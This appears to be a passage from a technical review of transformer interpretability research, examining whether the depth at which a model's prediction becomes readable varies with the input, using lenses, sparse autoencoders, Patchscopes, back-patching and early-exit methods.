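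But that check addresses a different objection, that the early states may not really favour "the". The worry about lucky guesses applies only if they do, so a successful check makes it more pressing. Gupta and colleagues also recorded the last time the final token entered rank 1, rather than the first time, and function words still came out earlier. This rules out tokens that reach rank 1 briefly and drop out again, but a default guess that happens to be right may never drop out, and would then pass this check too.

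The early preference for common tokens could also come partly from the lens. A lens that gets little useful information from an early state can reduce its error by predicting the average distribution of the model's outputs, in which common tokens rank highest. Gupta and colleagues reply that a biased lens would favour common tokens at every layer, whereas theirs does so only in the early ones. However, later states are more informative, so the lens's predictions would depend less on the average there. With the logit lens, which is not trained, common tokens were a minority of the early top guesses. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the logit lens's well-known failure to decode early layers, which is likely but leaves the preference without independent confirmation.

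A similar bias appears in the multiple-choice results. In the sentiment task, "positive" was ahead of "negative" on average until the last layer. A prompt whose answer was "positive" could therefore look settled from the middle layers on, even though the model processed "negative" prompts the same way.

A fairer comparison would hold predictability constant. Riccio and Maturo (2026), in *The Depth of a Prediction*, come close to this with ten GPT-2, OPT and Pythia models. They used the tuned lens to follow the surprisal *s* of each word in a text, which is the negative log of the probability that the model gives it. The resolution depth is the average relative depth at which the surprisal changes, weighted by the size of each change:

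D = Σᵢ vᵢ|sᵢ − sᵢ₋₁| / Σᵢ |sᵢ − sᵢ₋₁|

where vᵢ is the relative depth of step *i*. They then compared words with about the same final surprisal. Among these, function words were slightly more common in the late group than in the early one, at 55% against 50%, and the late words were also more frequent in general. In GPT-2 XL, "the" was among the commonest words in both groups.

So function words do not settle early as a class. The gap that Gupta and colleagues found may be due in large part to how predictable most determiners are, and to the default in their favour. The two studies use different measures, though, since Riccio and Maturo track the word that actually comes next and Gupta and colleagues track the model's own prediction. Riccio and Maturo suggest that late words are those that can't be determined from the nearby words and depend on the wider context. People also read these words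 a little more slowly than equally surprising words that resolve early, though the effect was small and varied between collections of text. Reading time is a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the model, so this result gives the second view some support.

Both studies used the released tuned lenses, and Riccio and Maturo report that a later version of the tuned-lens paper describes them as severely undertrained. Better lenses might decode some tokens sooner, so the figures of 5, 20 and 27 are best treated as rough.

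### Different computations, or the same one moving?

Even if every readout were accurate, the results for facts would also fit a fixed schedule, in which each kind of computation always finishes by the same layer. To produce "New", the model has to retrieve where the Statue of Liberty is, but to produce "City" after "New York", it may only have to complete a familiar name. If Pythia always completed names by layer 12 and always retrieved locations by layer 27, the averages would be the same. The results for determiners and nouns are ambiguous in the same way. Gupta and colleagues show that the layer at which a prediction becomes readable depends on what the model is predicting, but not that the same computation moves to a later layer when the input gets harder.

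That would require comparing the same task on easier and harder inputs. *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First* (Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend, 2021) does this for seven of Tenney and colleagues' tasks, using 12-layer BERT. The researchers grouped examples by how far apart the relevant words were. For coreference, semantic roles, grammatical links and one other task, the expected layer rose as they included longer distances. By changing the mix of distances, they could put the seven tasks in 196 different orders. For example, grammatical links came before entity labels when the two were compared at the same distance, whatever that distance was, but came after them when all the links were long and all the entity names were short.

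This is the best evidence here that a single kind of task can become readable later on harder inputs, but it doesn't show that a computation moves. The expected layer is calculated for a group of examples, and connecting two distant words might involve steps that neighbouring words don't need. In that case, the model would run the extra steps at later layers while the shared steps stayed where they were.

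In a small study, *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models*, Kongmanee (2025) had a model answer questions from several documents, only one of which contained the answer. Kongmanee varied that document's position, which should not change the correct answer. With the document in the middle, the correct token first ranked highest in the logit lens at about the same layer as before, but took more layers to settle there. The delay was shorter when the document came first or last. The model may have retrieved the answer later, or retrieved it at the usual layer and then needed longer to rule out answers from the other documents. The logit lens can't distinguish these possibilities, because it shows only which token ranks highest. Distinguishing them would require patching the state at successive layers and checking whether the layers that supply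 the answer change with the document's position.

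## The case that one operation can happen at several depths

On the third view, the layer at which a step happens can change for reasons unrelated to difficulty. Given the prompt "The arena in the film Gladiator is in the city of", the model has to identify the arena as the Colosseum before it can look up where the Colosseum is, whereas "The Colosseum is in the city of" gives it the name from the start. The lookup from the Colosseum to Rome might then happen at layer 9 on the Colosseum prompt and at layer 18 on the Gladiator prompt. Because each layer has its own weights, this is possible only if training has stored the same link, or the same skill, at more than one depth.

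### One dictionary for every layer

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that approximates a model's internal state as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. Ideally, each entry, or feature, stands for one recognisable thing, such as French text. Researchers usually train a separate dictionary for each layer, which makes it hard to tell whether a feature at layer 10 and another at layer 11 are the same. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (Lawson, Farnik and colleagues, 2024) instead trains a single dictionary on the residual stream at all layers. Each layer's state is a separate training example, which the autoencoder must describe with at most 32 features. The experiments mainly used Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, with checks on GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B.

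"Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs" reports that a feature was often active at only one layer for any given token, and that this layer differed from token to token. The researchers had expected a feature to switch on at some layer and stay on, because the residual stream carries earlier results forward.

To measure this, write aⱼ(t, *l*) for the activation of feature *j* on token *t* at layer *l*. The share of the feature's activation that falls at layer *l* is

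P(*l* | t, j) = aⱼ(t, *l*) / Σₖ aⱼ(t, k)

where the sum runs over all layers *k*. The variance of this distribution is zero if the feature is active at only one layer. Suppose a feature is active only at layer 4 on half of its tokens and only at layer 12 on the other half. The variance within each token is 0, but the variance over all the tokens together is 16.

In the trained dictionaries, the variance in a feature's layer within a single token was only about 1–10% of its variance over all tokens. The other 90–99% must come from differences between tokens in the feature's average layer. Features also ranged widely across layers, and their variance over all tokens was 54–88% of the total, where 0% would mean that every feature was active at only one layer and 100% that no feature favoured any layer more than other features did.

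This comes close to the claim that the same thing appears at different depths on different inputs, but a feature's activity doesn't always show where its information is. The residual stream grows with depth, and Lawson and colleagues rescale every state to a common size, so an update that stays in the sum unchanged becomes a smaller part of it. The update may then drop out of the top 32 features while a probe could still read it. That would explain why features seem so brief within a token, but not why they appear at different layers on different tokens.

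A more serious problem is that a dictionary entry may not mean the same thing at every depth. A direction that marks French text at layer 3 could mark something else at layer 12, because the coordinates drift. Lawson and colleagues checked for the opposite problem, near-identical entries that serve different layers, and found few. When they passed the states of small Pythia models through tuned lenses first, the 54–88% fell to 37–41%, and features were active at more layers for a given token. Some of the apparent movement therefore depends on the coordinates, but much of it remains.

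The tokens also differ in ways that could affect where a feature appears. A feature for French text might appear at layer 2 on "bonjour" and at layer 8 on "table", which is also an English word. That would fit both the second view and the third. Two layers can also write the same feature by different means, so finding it at both doesn't show that they carry out the same operation.

### When one fact has to wait for another

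Questions that chain two facts allow a more specific test. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) uses prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The first hop leads from the song to John Lennon, and the second from Lennon to Yoko Ono. Lennon is the bridge entity, the intermediate answer that the prompt never mentions. The paper introduces 82,020 such prompts and tests samples of them on six Llama and Pythia models with 32 to 80 layers.

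To find out when a model has identified Lennon, they used a readout introduced in *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024). It copies a state from the original run into a second run on a different prompt, which leads the model to put the state into words. Biran and colleagues' second prompt describes Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung in turn and ends with a placeholder, "x". They replace the state at "x" with the one they want to read, and the model continues the text with a name and a description. Patchscopes often works in early layers where the logit lens fails. For instance, Ghandeharioun and colleagues read the state at the last word of "Alexander the Great" at successive layers and got first Great Britain, then the Great Depression, and finally Alexander.

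On prompts that Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the bridge entity first became readable at the song title's position, at layer 8.9 on average, and the final answer became readable at the last position, at layer 13.5. The order was the same in the other five models, including the 80-layer Llama 3 70B, where the averages were 27.1 and 30.7. Information about the bridge entity reached the last position mostly in the middle layers. Biran and colleagues tested this partly by blocking attention between the two positions.

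If the model really identifies Lennon as an intermediate step, it looks up his spouse later than it would in a prompt that names him. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations* found that the lower layers already enrich a named subject with its attributes, so the marriage would be available in early layers when the prompt names Lennon, but only after the first hop when it doesn't. This comparison is indirect, however, because Biran and colleagues did not measure the same fact in both positions.

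The depth of the first hop also varied. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge entity became readable at layer 11.9 on prompts where the model failed despite answering each hop correctly on its own, three layers later than on prompts where it succeeded. The bridge entity became readable later on failed prompts in four of the six models, but slightly earlier in the other two. Since the failed and successful prompts involve different facts, even the three-layer gap may reflect how well the model had learned those facts.

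### Moving a late state back to an earlier layer

Biran and colleagues suspected that the second hop fails when the first finishes too late. They tested this with back-patching. They ran the model on a prompt, saved the state at one position at a later layer, and ran the same prompt again with that state pasted into the same position at an earlier layer. A state that already represents Lennon thus passes again through the layers that might retrieve his spouse.

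Back-patching produced the right answer for 32–66% of the prompts that a model had failed despite having learned both facts, depending on the model and the position. A prompt counts as a success if any pair of layers worked, and there are 496 such pairs in a 32-layer model and 3,160 in an 80-layer model. Choosing the pair this way requires knowing the answer, so these figures are an upper limit on what back-patching could achieve without that knowledge. Biran and colleagues also report that all the prompts the model had answered correctly stayed correct, but this requires only one pair per prompt that preserves the right answer.

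Some of the successes may be luck. One could estimate how many by counting how often the same search produces a particular wrong answer, such as the spouse of another musician. But the successful layer pairs formed a pattern. At the last position in Llama 2 13B, back-patching worked best when it moved a state from the upper layers to the lower ones. *Auto-Patching* (2025) also found that the choice of layer matters on average. When it always moved states by five layers, accuracy on two-hop questions was highest for states from around layers 10 to 12.

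The result can support or count against the third view. The lower layers completed the second hop when they received a state that contained the first hop's result, so the lookup can run at a depth where it would not normally run on that prompt. But without back-patching, the model got the answer wrong. Biran and colleagues infer that the later layers sometimes lack knowledge that the earlier ones contain. In that case, the lookup fails when its input arrives late, rather than moving to a later layer. However, back-patching also gives the model more layers in which to finish, so the later layers may have contained the fact but had too little depth left to use it.

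Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined this more closely in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* by training an eight-layer transformer from scratch on 40,000 invented facts about 2,000 entities. Most of the facts also appeared in two-hop training questions, but 5% appeared only on their own. The model learned to answer new two-hop questions if the second fact had appeared in two-hop questions during training. If the second fact had appeared only on its own, accuracy stayed near chance, although the model could recall that fact when asked directly.

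The reason seems to be that the upper layers had never needed to look those facts up. On direct questions, the lower layers had found the answer by layer 5, and the upper layers mostly converted it into an output through an almost linear transformation. On two-hop questions, the upper layers had to combine the bridge entity with the second relation, which a linear map could not do nearly as well. Accuracy improved substantially when Zhang and colleagues trained the upper layers further on those facts, and also when they made both halves of the model share the same weights.

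So the same lookup can exist at two depths, but in this model it did only for facts that training had used at both. Something similar may happen in large models. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) tested 41 of them on two-hop questions, requiring an immediate answer with no written steps. The best models combined two facts they knew in about 80% of cases when the bridge entity was a country, but in only about 6% when it was a year. This may be because the upper layers hold many facts about countries and few about years, but Yang and colleagues did not test where the facts are stored. To get around this problem, *Back Attention* (2025) proposes letting lower layers attend to states that higher layers have already computed, a built-in counterpart to back-patching.

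### Answers that appear before the steps leading to them

If a model works through a chain one hop at a time, each bridge entity should become readable before the entities that depend on it. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this on MQuAKE, a set of multi-hop questions that Csordás and colleagues also used. They selected questions of two to four hops for which GPT-J 6B or Llama 3 8B correctly answered both the full question and each hop on its own. They applied Patchscopes at the last token of the subject, where the chain starts, and at the last token of the question.

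The table below lists the average first layer at which each entity became readable for four-hop questions in Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers. The filtered rows keep only the 10% of Patchscopes outputs that most resemble the original question.

| Position and filter | Subject | Bridge 1 | Bridge 2 | Bridge 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject token, unfiltered | 4.37 | 5.61 | 5.59 | 4.06 | 4.64 |
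| Last token, unfiltered | 28.22 | 19.43 | 13.18 | 6.08 | 4.24 |
| Subject token, filtered | 4.40 | 5.93 | 3.33 | 6.94 | 10.26 |
| Last token, filtered | 27.88 | 21.00 | 15.39 | 6.96 | 5.76 |

In the unfiltered results, the answer appeared at the last token at layer 4.24, before the first bridge entity appeared at the subject token at layer 5.61. Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion. The gap of 1.4 layers shrinks to 0.2 with the filter in the table, and to 0.8 with another filter that keeps the best 10% of outputs for each question. GPT-J shows no inversion, since its first bridge entity became readable at layer 5.37 and its answer at layer 9.47, though only 42 four-hop questions qualified.

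Individual questions vary more than these averages suggest. Among the Llama 3 questions where both entities were readable, the answer appeared at an earlier layer than the first bridge in 37% of two-hop, 46% of three-hop and 70% of four-hop questions. The four-hop figure comes from only 116 questions and has a 95% confidence interval of 61–77%. Liu and colleagues' statement that two-hop questions show no inversion is true only of the averages, which are layer 4.61 for the bridge and 10.11 for the answer.

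To explain the inversions, Liu and colleagues extend the account in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations*. They propose that the early feed-forward networks recall many associated entities at once, at several token positions, and that these entities can include the final answer. Attention in later layers then extracts the entity that answers the question. The hop-by-hop order that Biran and colleagues saw would be the most common order, but not the only one.

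They tested whether the early recall matters by replacing individual states with corrupted ones from a run with noise added to the subject. In GPT-J, corrupting the early-layer states of the last few tokens lowered the probability of the right answer more than corrupting the subject's states did, especially on questions with more hops. In Llama 3 8B, the last tokens mattered much less than the subject. Llama 3 8B, which has the clearest inversion, therefore seems to depend little on the early states in which the answer is readable. GPT-J depends on them more, but on average its answer becomes readable only after the first bridge.

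Even if every early reading were correct, inversion would not mean that the last hop had moved to an earlier layer. Four sequential lookups could hardly finish by layer 4, so the model would more likely have gone straight from the words of the question to the answer, which is a different operation from looking up a fact about the last bridge entity. The answer's readout depth would still vary between questions, because only some allow the direct route.

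### Shortcuts and false early readings

That direct route may be a shortcut that involves no chaining. For example, a model could answer "United States" when asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, just because texts about her often mention the United States. Yang and colleagues found that 85% of the questions in one earlier dataset were open to such shortcuts. For their own test, they dropped every question whose starting entity and answer appeared together in any of 4.8 billion documents, which left 7,232 questions.

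Liu and colleagues did no comparable filtering. They required the model to know every single hop, which makes chaining possible but doesn't rule out a shortcut. If many MQuAKE questions allow a shortcut, that could also partly explain why depth scores stayed flat as the number of hops rose. Biran and colleagues did drop prompts that the model still answered after they removed the song title or the word "performer". This should catch the strongest associations, but not those that only the full wording triggers.

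Shortcuts are less likely to explain all of the two-hop results. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) tested whether increasing a model's internal recall of the bridge entity made its answer more consistent with its stored knowledge of that entity. They found signs of both hops in more than 80% of prompts for some types of relation. Averaged over all types, the evidence was strong for the first hop but only moderate for the second. So models probably chain facts on some prompts and use shortcuts on others.

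The other explanation is that Patchscopes finds entities that the states do not encode. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that states from early layers can produce more or less random text, which may include a common name, such as that of a country. If longer chains end at common names more often, chance matches alone would make inversion more frequent with more hops.

The filters were supposed to remove such hits. At the subject token, filtering moved the answer's first readable layer from 4.64 to 10.26, but the bridge entity's only from 5.61 to 5.93. Discarding outputs tends to delay the first remaining hit, but that should affect both entities, so the difference suggests that many early readings of the answer at the subject token were accidental. At the last token, where the inversion appears, the answer's first readable layer moved only from 4.24 to 5.76, so those readings survived filtering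 better.

The scoring rule makes chance hits more likely. Biran and colleagues pasted each state into every layer of the second run and sampled three continuations each time. In a 32-layer model, this gives each state 96 chances to produce the right name. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) trained a model on invented people with randomly assigned traits, then used Patchscopes with a model that had not learned those traits. Under a similar rule, which counted a hit at any layer, the second model scored 24% for favourite sport and 27% for favourite board game, but at most 10% for the other four traits. They attribute the higher scores to chance, since there are few sports and board games to guess from.

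Patchscopes can also add knowledge during the second run, as Ghandeharioun and colleagues warned. Li and colleagues tested this by giving the second model facts that the first had never learned. Patchscopes still returned the right trait in 24–50% of cases, and those answers must have come from the second model. Biran and colleagues and Liu and colleagues use the same model for both runs, so any added facts are at least ones that model has learned. But a researcher can still be wrong about when the original run retrieved a fact. If the state at layer 5 represents only the song "Imagine", the second run could look up who performed it, and the researcher would conclude that the original run had found Lennon by layer 5.

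This affects the average order of the two hops in Biran and colleagues' results less than it affects the exact layer on any one prompt. Blocking attention and back-patching also support the average order, and both change the model's output rather than decode a state. The exact layer has no such support, and the inversion depends on gaps of about one layer. Searching the same states for the answers to unrelated questions would be a useful control. If Patchscopes found those answers almost as early and almost as often, the inversion would be an artefact.

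### What interchangeable layers would explain

An operation could change depth more easily if neighbouring layers were partly interchangeable. Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, mainly on Llama 2 7B and BERT-Large. They left the first and last few layers alone and skipped the middle layers, reversed or shuffled their order, or replaced them all with copies of the centre layer. They also ran the middle layers in parallel on the same input and averaged the results.

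Performance declined gradually in most of these tests. Shuffling the layers did less harm than reversing them, and both did less harm than skipping the same layers, so a layer can still contribute when it receives a state from a different depth than usual. The states in the middle layers were also similar to one another. Sun and colleagues conclude that these layers share a representation space, so one layer can use another's output without the layers between them converting it.

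Replacing the middle layers with copies of the centre layer did the most damage by far, even more than removing them. Sun and colleagues take this as evidence that the middle layers perform different functions. Their appendix gives another possible explanation, that repeatedly adding similar updates pushes the state outside the range later layers can handle. This test alone therefore can't establish how different the functions are. The model performed better with the middle layers shuffled than with them skipped, which is stronger evidence that each layer adds something of its own.

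Layer order mattered more for some tasks than for others, and scores fell fastest on GSM8K and on ARC, a set of science exam questions. In one GSM8K problem, the model running its middle layers in parallel set up the right calculations but multiplied 16.50 by 3 and got 50.50 instead of 49.50. Arithmetic probably requires one layer to use another's result, which is impossible when the layers all run on the same input.

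A shared representation space would explain why back-patching can work, since a lower layer must be able to use a state from a higher one. It would also keep a result usable if it arrives a few layers late. If the model identifies the Colosseum at layer 12 on one prompt and at layer 14 on another, layer 15 could use the result on both. It is a less convincing explanation for the features that Lawson and colleagues found at varying layers, because most of their models were from the Pythia family, and Sun and colleagues found Pythia 6.9B less tolerant of layer reordering than Llama 2 or Mistral.

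It also wouldn't explain how a lookup could happen at a layer that doesn't store the fact. When Sun and colleagues shuffle the layers, each layer keeps its weights, so whatever layer 9 stores about the Colosseum is still available, but at a different point in the run. In normal use the order never changes, so if a name becomes available only after layer 9, it is too late to use what that layer stores about it.

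## Does an early correct readout mean the computation is finished?

Much of the evidence that depth varies with the input comes from readouts. If a lens first ranks "Rome" top at layer 9 on one prompt and at layer 18 on another, we can infer that the model retrieved the fact nine layers later on the second prompt only if an answer becomes readable at about the layer where the model produces it. This assumption can fail, because a readout can miss an answer that the state already contains or return one that only later layers will compute.

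### Lenses that read an answer too late

Belrose and colleagues developed the tuned lens because the logit lens often gave no useful predictions. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top token was often the input token itself through more than half the layers. Given "The Colosseum is in the city of", such a lens would return "of", and a researcher might think the model had not yet begun to predict the next word. Gupta and colleagues think the logit lens's early predictions are mostly uncommon tokens simply because most of the vocabulary is uncommon, as would be expected if the predictions were close to random.

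The logit lens is also biased towards certain tokens regardless of the text. To measure this bias, Belrose and colleagues averaged the probability of each token over a large sample of text, for both the lens and the model's final output. If the model gives "the" an average probability of 5%, an unbiased lens should do the same. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the KL divergence between the two averages was 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits. The tuned lens has a much smaller bias and predicts the next token much better.

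The choice of lens can change which inputs seem to need more layers. Belrose and colleagues compared the layer at which Pythia 12B's answer stopped changing with the number of training steps the model took to learn that answer. On QQP, a task of identifying duplicate questions, the rank correlation was 0.59 with the tuned lens and −0.34 with the logit lens. The tuned lens gave the higher correlation on 8 of 11 tasks.

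The choice of lens can also shift the apparent location of a mechanism. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) traces how a model gets from "best of times" to "worst". The logit lens revealed the components responsible only at layers 9 to 11. For the same computation, the tuned lens revealed them from layer 3, including a feed-forward unit in layer 5 whose output decodes to "opposite".

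The tuned lens doesn't work everywhere. *LatentLens* (2026) applied it to the image tokens of language models that also process images. The tuned lens did better than the logit lens by 1.8 percentage points in one pairing of language model and image encoder, and worse in the other three. Some states may affect what a model does even though neither lens can read them. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) describes vectors that make a model perform a task when added to its state, although the logit lens can't decode them. A simplified tuned lens, which could only rescale and shift each coordinate, didn't help in most of the models.

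### Lenses that run ahead of the model

A trained lens can return the right answer before the model has computed it. Suppose the state at layer 6 identifies the Colosseum but contains no information about its city, which the model retrieves at layer 18. The tuned lens for layer 6 is trained to match the model's final output, "Rome", and the easiest way to do so is to map states representing the Colosseum to "Rome". The lens would then return "Rome" twelve layers before the model retrieved it.

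Because the lens learns only from the model's output, it can't return facts that the model doesn't know, but it can return facts that the model stores in later layers. Belrose and colleagues tested whether the lens relies on the same features as the model. They found the directions in the state that most affected the lens's prediction, removed each one from the model's own state, and measured how much the final output changed. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and every direction that mattered to the lens also mattered to the model. This is good evidence that the lens isn't using irrelevant features. But a direction that identifies the Colosseum would pass the test even if the model hadn't done the lookup yet, because the later layers need that direction to do it.

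*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduced the Jacobian lens, reports that on prompts requiring unspoken intermediate steps, the tuned lens tended to skip those steps and return the final output early. Barez and colleagues likewise warn that the tuned lens can hide intermediate steps. The Jacobian lens did show such steps. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence. The lens returned "arithmetic" in the earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven", and in the last few layers the next piece of the word the model was copying.

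A word that ranks high in the Jacobian lens isn't necessarily a finished result. The lens averages over a thousand prompts, so it finds words that the state tends to make the model produce, at the current token or a later one. The model may still need to do more computation before it produces them.

Deng (2026), in *Wrong Before Right*, compares lenses more directly. Deng used 278 pairs of prompts in which a single difference, such as a negation, reversed which of two words was correct. In many models, the middle layers favoured the wrong word and the late layers corrected this. The wrong preference was smaller when measured with a tuned lens trained on the same kind of prompt, but returned with one trained on general text. Deng concludes that the first lens had learned the correction that the late layers would make.

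When Deng copied middle-layer states into a neutral prompt, the model tended to produce the wrong word. This is evidence that the preference for that word was real, and not just a result of the lens trained on general text fitting these prompts less well. The logit lens greatly overestimated the preference in one Llama model, giving 0.72, compared with 0.023 when Deng measured it by copying states.

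### Stopping once the answer appears

Early exit tests early readouts in practice, because it uses them as the model's output. It depends on the top prediction settling before the last layer, which is also what prediction depth measures. *Looking Beyond The Top-1* (2024) calls this saturation, following a 2022 paper by Geva and colleagues, and extends the idea to the tokens ranked second, third and so on. In one example, "toy" settled in first place at layer 44, "ball" in second at layer 45 and "ribbon" in third at layer 46. So the top token can be final while the order of the alternatives is still changing, which matters if the user samples from several likely tokens.

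Saturation can be confirmed only by running the remaining layers, which defeats the purpose of stopping early. Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling*, proposed a method known as CALM that uses confidence instead. It works as follows for each new token:

1. After layer *i*, apply the output matrix to the current state and calculate a confidence score cᵢ between 0 and 1.
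2. If cᵢ is at least as high as a threshold λ, output the top token and skip the remaining layers. Otherwise, run the next layer and repeat.
3. Fill in the missing states at the skipped layers, because later tokens may need to attend to them.

The score can be the gap between the two highest probabilities, the similarity between the states before and after a layer, or the output of a small classifier trained to predict whether the top token will change. The probability gap usually saved the most layers.

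For example, suppose a model with eight layers has to continue "The Colosseum is in the city of", and λ is 0.6. At layer 1, "the" has a probability of 0.30 and "Rome" 0.20, so the confidence is 0.10. At layer 2, "Rome" has 0.45 and "Italy" 0.25, so the confidence is 0.20. At layer 3, "Rome" has 0.80 and "Italy" 0.10. The confidence is now 0.70, so the model outputs "Rome" and skips layers 4 to 8. When it processes the next token, attention in layer 6 needs the previous position's state after layer 5, which the model never computed. CALM uses a copy of the state after layer 3 instead, and layer 6 applies its own weights to that copy.

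To choose λ, Schuster and colleagues start with a high threshold and lower it in small steps. At each step, they generate whole texts for a set of sample prompts and compare them with the full model's texts. They stop when a statistical test can no longer confirm that the difference is small enough, and keep the last threshold that passed. If D measures the difference between two texts and δ is the largest average difference that the user will accept, this procedure guarantees that

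P( E[D(Y₍early₎, Y₍full₎)] ≤ δ ) ≥ 0.95

The user can also limit the loss of quality compared with reference answers. *Fast and Robust Early-Exiting Framework for Autoregressive Language Models* (2023) instead sets the threshold by tracking how often a shallow version of the model agrees with the full one during text generation. A threshold that satisfies the guarantee could still fail on every prompt of some uncommon kind, as could a layer chosen by its average score.

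Schuster and colleagues tested CALM on T5, a model with an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output. The table gives the average number of decoder layers used per token, out of eight. The permitted loss is on a quality scale from 0 to 1. The oracle exits at the first layer whose top token matches the full model's.

| Task | Permitted loss 0.02 | Permitted loss 0.05 | Oracle |
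|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising news | 3.75 | 1.73 | 1.5 |
| Translating English to French | 3.19 | 1.96 | 1.3 |
| Answering questions about a passage | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.2 |

In a summarization experiment, the oracle scored 38.24 on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with a reference text, compared with 38.32 for the full model. This suggests that most tokens needed only one or two decoder layers. But the encoder had already processed the whole article through all its layers, and each decoder layer could use the result. Schuster and colleagues had also trained the decoder to predict the next token from every layer, which ordinary language models don't learn to do.

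### Early exit in current models

Early exit looks much less promising in recent models that haven't had such training. Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, compared the logits at each layer with the final ones and let the model exit once they were similar enough. This exit rule is also an oracle, since it requires the final logits. They then looked for the similarity threshold that skipped the most layers while lowering accuracy by at most five points.

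Llama 2 7B could skip 4.7% of its layers on MMLU and 2.1% on GSM8K. Llama 3 8B could skip only 0.18% and 0.04%, which on MMLU is about one layer every 17 tokens. Llama 4 Scout, Qwen2-7B and Qwen3-8B all skipped less than 1%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b skipped the most, at 7.3% on MMLU and 4.5% on GSM8K.

Wei and colleagues attribute the decline to newer training methods that leave fewer layers redundant. Pythia 12B's middle layers became less similar to its last layer during training. An instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B settled later than the base version. Larger models generally had more potential for early exit.

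They also found that the similarity between middle and final states varied little from one input to another. This fits a fixed schedule of broad stages. But a state is made up of many features, so the overall similarity could stay the same even if one fact appeared five layers later.

The answer may have been present in the middle layers despite the low figures. Wei and colleagues applied the model's own output matrix to each layer without training a translation, so their method may have had the same problems as the logit lens. They also required the logits to be similar overall, which is stricter than requiring the same top token.

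Shen and Zou (2026), in *River-LLM*, got a very different result for Llama 3.2 1B with trained exit layers. More than half the tokens could exit early without changing the output. If choosing the exit and filling in the missing states took no time, the model could run 3.3 times as fast on GSM8K with a 6% drop in accuracy. The two studies differ in model size and exit rule, but the trained exit layer probably explains much of the gap. It can translate an early state into the form that the output matrix needs. Because it has the structure of an ordinary transformer layer, it can also do some of the skipped layers' work, so a successful exit doesn't show that the state already contained the answer.

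### Right midway, wrong at the end

Early readouts can also be correct when the final output is wrong. Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018), in *Shallow-Deep Networks*, called this overthinking. They attached six classifiers at different depths before the last layer to each of four kinds of image network. At least one of the six was right on up to about 95% of all images, and on up to about half of the images that the full network got wrong. Some of those correct answers would be luck, since an image counted if any of the six was right. But stopping early also raised accuracy from 12% to 84% on images with a hidden trigger that an attacker had trained the network to misclassify.

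Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, found a similar effect in language models. Each prompt contained labelled examples followed by a new case to label. In some prompts, all the labels were systematically wrong, for instance with every positive review marked "negative". With these prompts, GPT-J labelled 37.4% of new cases correctly across 14 datasets. Removing every layer after layer 16 raised accuracy to 47.7%. With correct examples, the same change lowered accuracy only from 65.5% to 64.0%. Belrose and colleagues later found the same pattern with the tuned lens in BLOOM and GPT-Neo, where accuracy peaked at an early layer and fell to chance by the last one.

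Attention in the late layers seems to cause this by copying wrong labels from the examples. Removing only the late attention heads raised GPT-J's accuracy to 47.6%, almost as much as removing the late layers entirely, whereas removing only the late feed-forward networks had little effect. Removing GPT-NeoX's late layers raised its accuracy by less than one point, which is within the margin of error, so the effect isn't equally strong in every model.

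Whether GPT-J had finished by layer 16 depends on what it was computing. The later layers made a correct answer wrong if the task was to judge the review, but they were still computing the correct prediction if the task was to predict the next token in a text that labels every positive review "negative". Prompts with right and wrong labels also diverged at similar layers across datasets, and in GPT-J they did so between layers 13 and 14 on all but two. The late change in the answer is therefore compatible with a fixed schedule.

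*From Brewing to Resolution* (2026) examined cases in which a model reading code had the right answer midway and then lost it. In 84 of these, the final answer was a wrong digit. In 65 of those 84, the logit lens showed the wrong digit taking a permanent lead at layers 22 to 27, most often at layer 22. Where attention seemed responsible, removing the attention update at the layer where the wrong digit took the lead restored the right answer in only 17% of cases, so the wrong digit probably built up over several layers. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) also used the logit lens, to track the late suppression of correct answers in letter-counting tasks.

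An early readout can be more accurate than the final output even when the model hasn't overthought. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026), Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4 models predicted sequences from a random process for which the ideal predictions can be calculated. Tuned lenses on the early and middle layers came closer to the ideal than the models' final outputs did, although the lenses were trained only on those outputs. The paper suggests that later layers pull the prediction towards patterns from ordinary text. But if the outputs contain errors that a linear map can't reproduce, a lens trained on them would learn a smoothed version, which could be more accurate than anything the model had computed.

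### What follows from a correct exit

If a model exits at layer 12 with the right token, the layers above were unnecessary for producing that token. Exiting early is an intervention as well as a readout, since those layers didn't run. But the result may have been in the state since layer 5, in a form the output matrix couldn't use until layer 12. Or the exit layer may have performed the last step itself. For common words such as "the", the model may also have reached the right token by default, before determining that this prompt called for it.

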